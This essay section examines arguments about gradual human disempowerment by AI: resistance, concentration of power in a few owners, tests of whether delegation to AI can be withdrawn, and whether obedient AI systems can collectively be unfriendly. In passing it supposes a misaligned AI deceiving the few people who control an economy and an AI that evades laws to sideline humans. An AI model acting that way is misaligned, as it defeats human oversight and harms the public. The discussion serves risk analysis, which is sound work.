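### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. Kasirzadeh, for example, thinks smaller harms could accumulate into a collapse. The paper says that this account and the one by Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

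Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so neither need develop as the United States does. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to happen in all of them despite these differences. People might even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case in which the mere expectation of extremely powerful AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect its development, which means that predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

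In the loop above, resistance of this kind would make g smaller. That is a gap in the original argument, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and fear that AI-equipped security forces would suppress it. The historical cases offer limited reassurance. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines. The screenwriters had more success, but the studios needed them to write. Timing matters because resistance is most likely to work while people can still withhold something others need.

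Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The gradual scenario might also unfold for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to respond as it emerges, while a takeover or coup might be too far advanced to stop by the time anyone noticed it. This is a good reason to work on sudden dangers first, but it is less comforting if the response depends on the influence that people are losing. Governments have also done less about climate change than their own scientists advised, even though it has been slow and well documented.

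### Would some people keep the power?

Several critics expect AI to concentrate power in a few people rather than remove it from humanity altogether. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argues for this view, assuming that AI systems don't seriously deceive their owners, that they don't receive strong property rights before people can trust them, and that no war threatens to destroy humanity. AI-run companies would then still belong to shareholders, who would receive the profits and could spend them as they liked.

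One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of these assumptions failing completely, and expected the one about AI rights to weaken first. Owners may also understand very little of what their companies do. The critic agreed that most shareholders don't follow their companies closely, but pointed out that the companies pay them anyway. The critic wanted a concrete story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and no human ends up rich. The critic asked how the shareholders would lose their money, and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the state from building monuments to machines while people starved.

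*Gradual Disempowerment* contains no such story. It does cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began and lost their dominance to entrepreneurs. This shows that owning property doesn't guarantee lasting power during rapid growth. But the aristocrats lost their power to other people, so the example fits the critic's view at least as well.

The better-supported prediction is therefore that most people could lose influence to a small number of owners and officials. For a family outside that group, it may matter little whether people or AI systems make the decisions that ruin them. The difference matters more for prevention, because competition law and limits on political spending can restrain human owners but would do little against an AI that ignored the law. This concentration of influence could also be a step towards humans losing it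 completely. If twenty people controlled an economy and relied on AI systems for everything they knew about it, a misaligned AI would need to deceive only those twenty people.

### Delegation that people can withdraw

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that delegating to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI could be less selfish and more competent than human decision-makers. Chin and colleagues' definition of control allows for this, since it depends on whether people achieve their goals.

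Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They need enough capacity to overcome obstacles. The parts of the system must also pursue goals that fit the overall goal.

They also observe that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. A city may not understand why its traffic software changes a light when it does. It is still in control if it can tell the software to put pedestrians first, see whether accidents fall, and go back to fixed timers if they don't. The city loses control when it can no longer do these things, even if traffic flows well.

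Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. These figures would measure how much people have delegated to AI, but not whether they could take it back. Chin and colleagues' four requirements suggest more direct signs of whether they could.

| What people need | Sign that they can withdraw the delegation | Sign that they may have lost control |
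|---|---|---|
| The ability to change goals | A legislature orders a benefits system to give more weight to hardship, and its decisions change within months | Every party promises the change, but no government manages to make it |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Human auditors can explain a random sample of decisions and correct the wrong ones | Only other AI systems can check the decisions, and nobody can check those systems |
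| Enough capacity | An agency runs for a week without AI in a planned exercise | The agency cancels the exercise because too few staff know how to do the work |
| Parts that fit the overall goal | Departments' AI systems follow a new instruction even when it lowers their own performance scores | Each department meets its targets while the problem they share gets worse |

Somebody has to run these tests, because an unused power looks the same whether or not it still works. If a minister has never overruled an AI system, the reason may be that its decisions were good or that overruling it would halt payments. The tests should also cover different groups separately. If an order from the president changes a system's behaviour but ten years of court rulings and elections do not, citizens have lost control of the system even though the president has only delegated it.

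Chin and colleagues cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues to judge any loss of control by its severity and its persistence. Severity is easier to observe, because no test can prove that a loss is permanent. Repeated tests can, however, show recovery getting harder. If an agency took a week to restore human decision-making in one test and six months in another a few years later, it would have good reason to stop delegating before it knew whether the process could still be reversed.

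### Can a society of obedient systems be unfriendly?

On the strict reading, a society of obedient AI systems is not unfriendly, because none of the systems has a goal of its own that conflicts with people's welfare. One could argue that the society as a whole has such a goal, for instance economic growth regardless of the harm to people. It does behave a little like an agent, in that if one country restricts automation, investment moves to another, much as a machine pursuing a goal would look for a way around an obstacle.

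But the investors want profit, and people lose influence only as a side effect. If a law in every major market made it more profitable to keep people in charge, the same investors would work to keep them there. An AI that wanted people out of the way would keep looking for a way to remove them despite the law. A society of obedient systems is therefore easier to correct than one powerful unfriendly AI, as long as people can still pass and enforce such a law.

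The broad reading does allow the label "unfriendly" if one should expect the systems together to seriously harm people. The label applies to the group and not to its members, as with the agents that bid down couriers' wages. It is useful as a warning to anyone who tests AI systems one at a time, since every system in the group could pass.

A Friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense, unlike an obedient one, might refuse to help the warehouse company abolish the retraining levy if it expected workers to suffer, which would interrupt the loop at one point. But it would have much less reason to refuse to keep a firm's accounts or plan its deliveries, because that work is useful and hurts nobody directly. Friendly AIs could therefore still take over people's work one harmless job at a time, and people would need some way to keep their influence once nobody depended on them.
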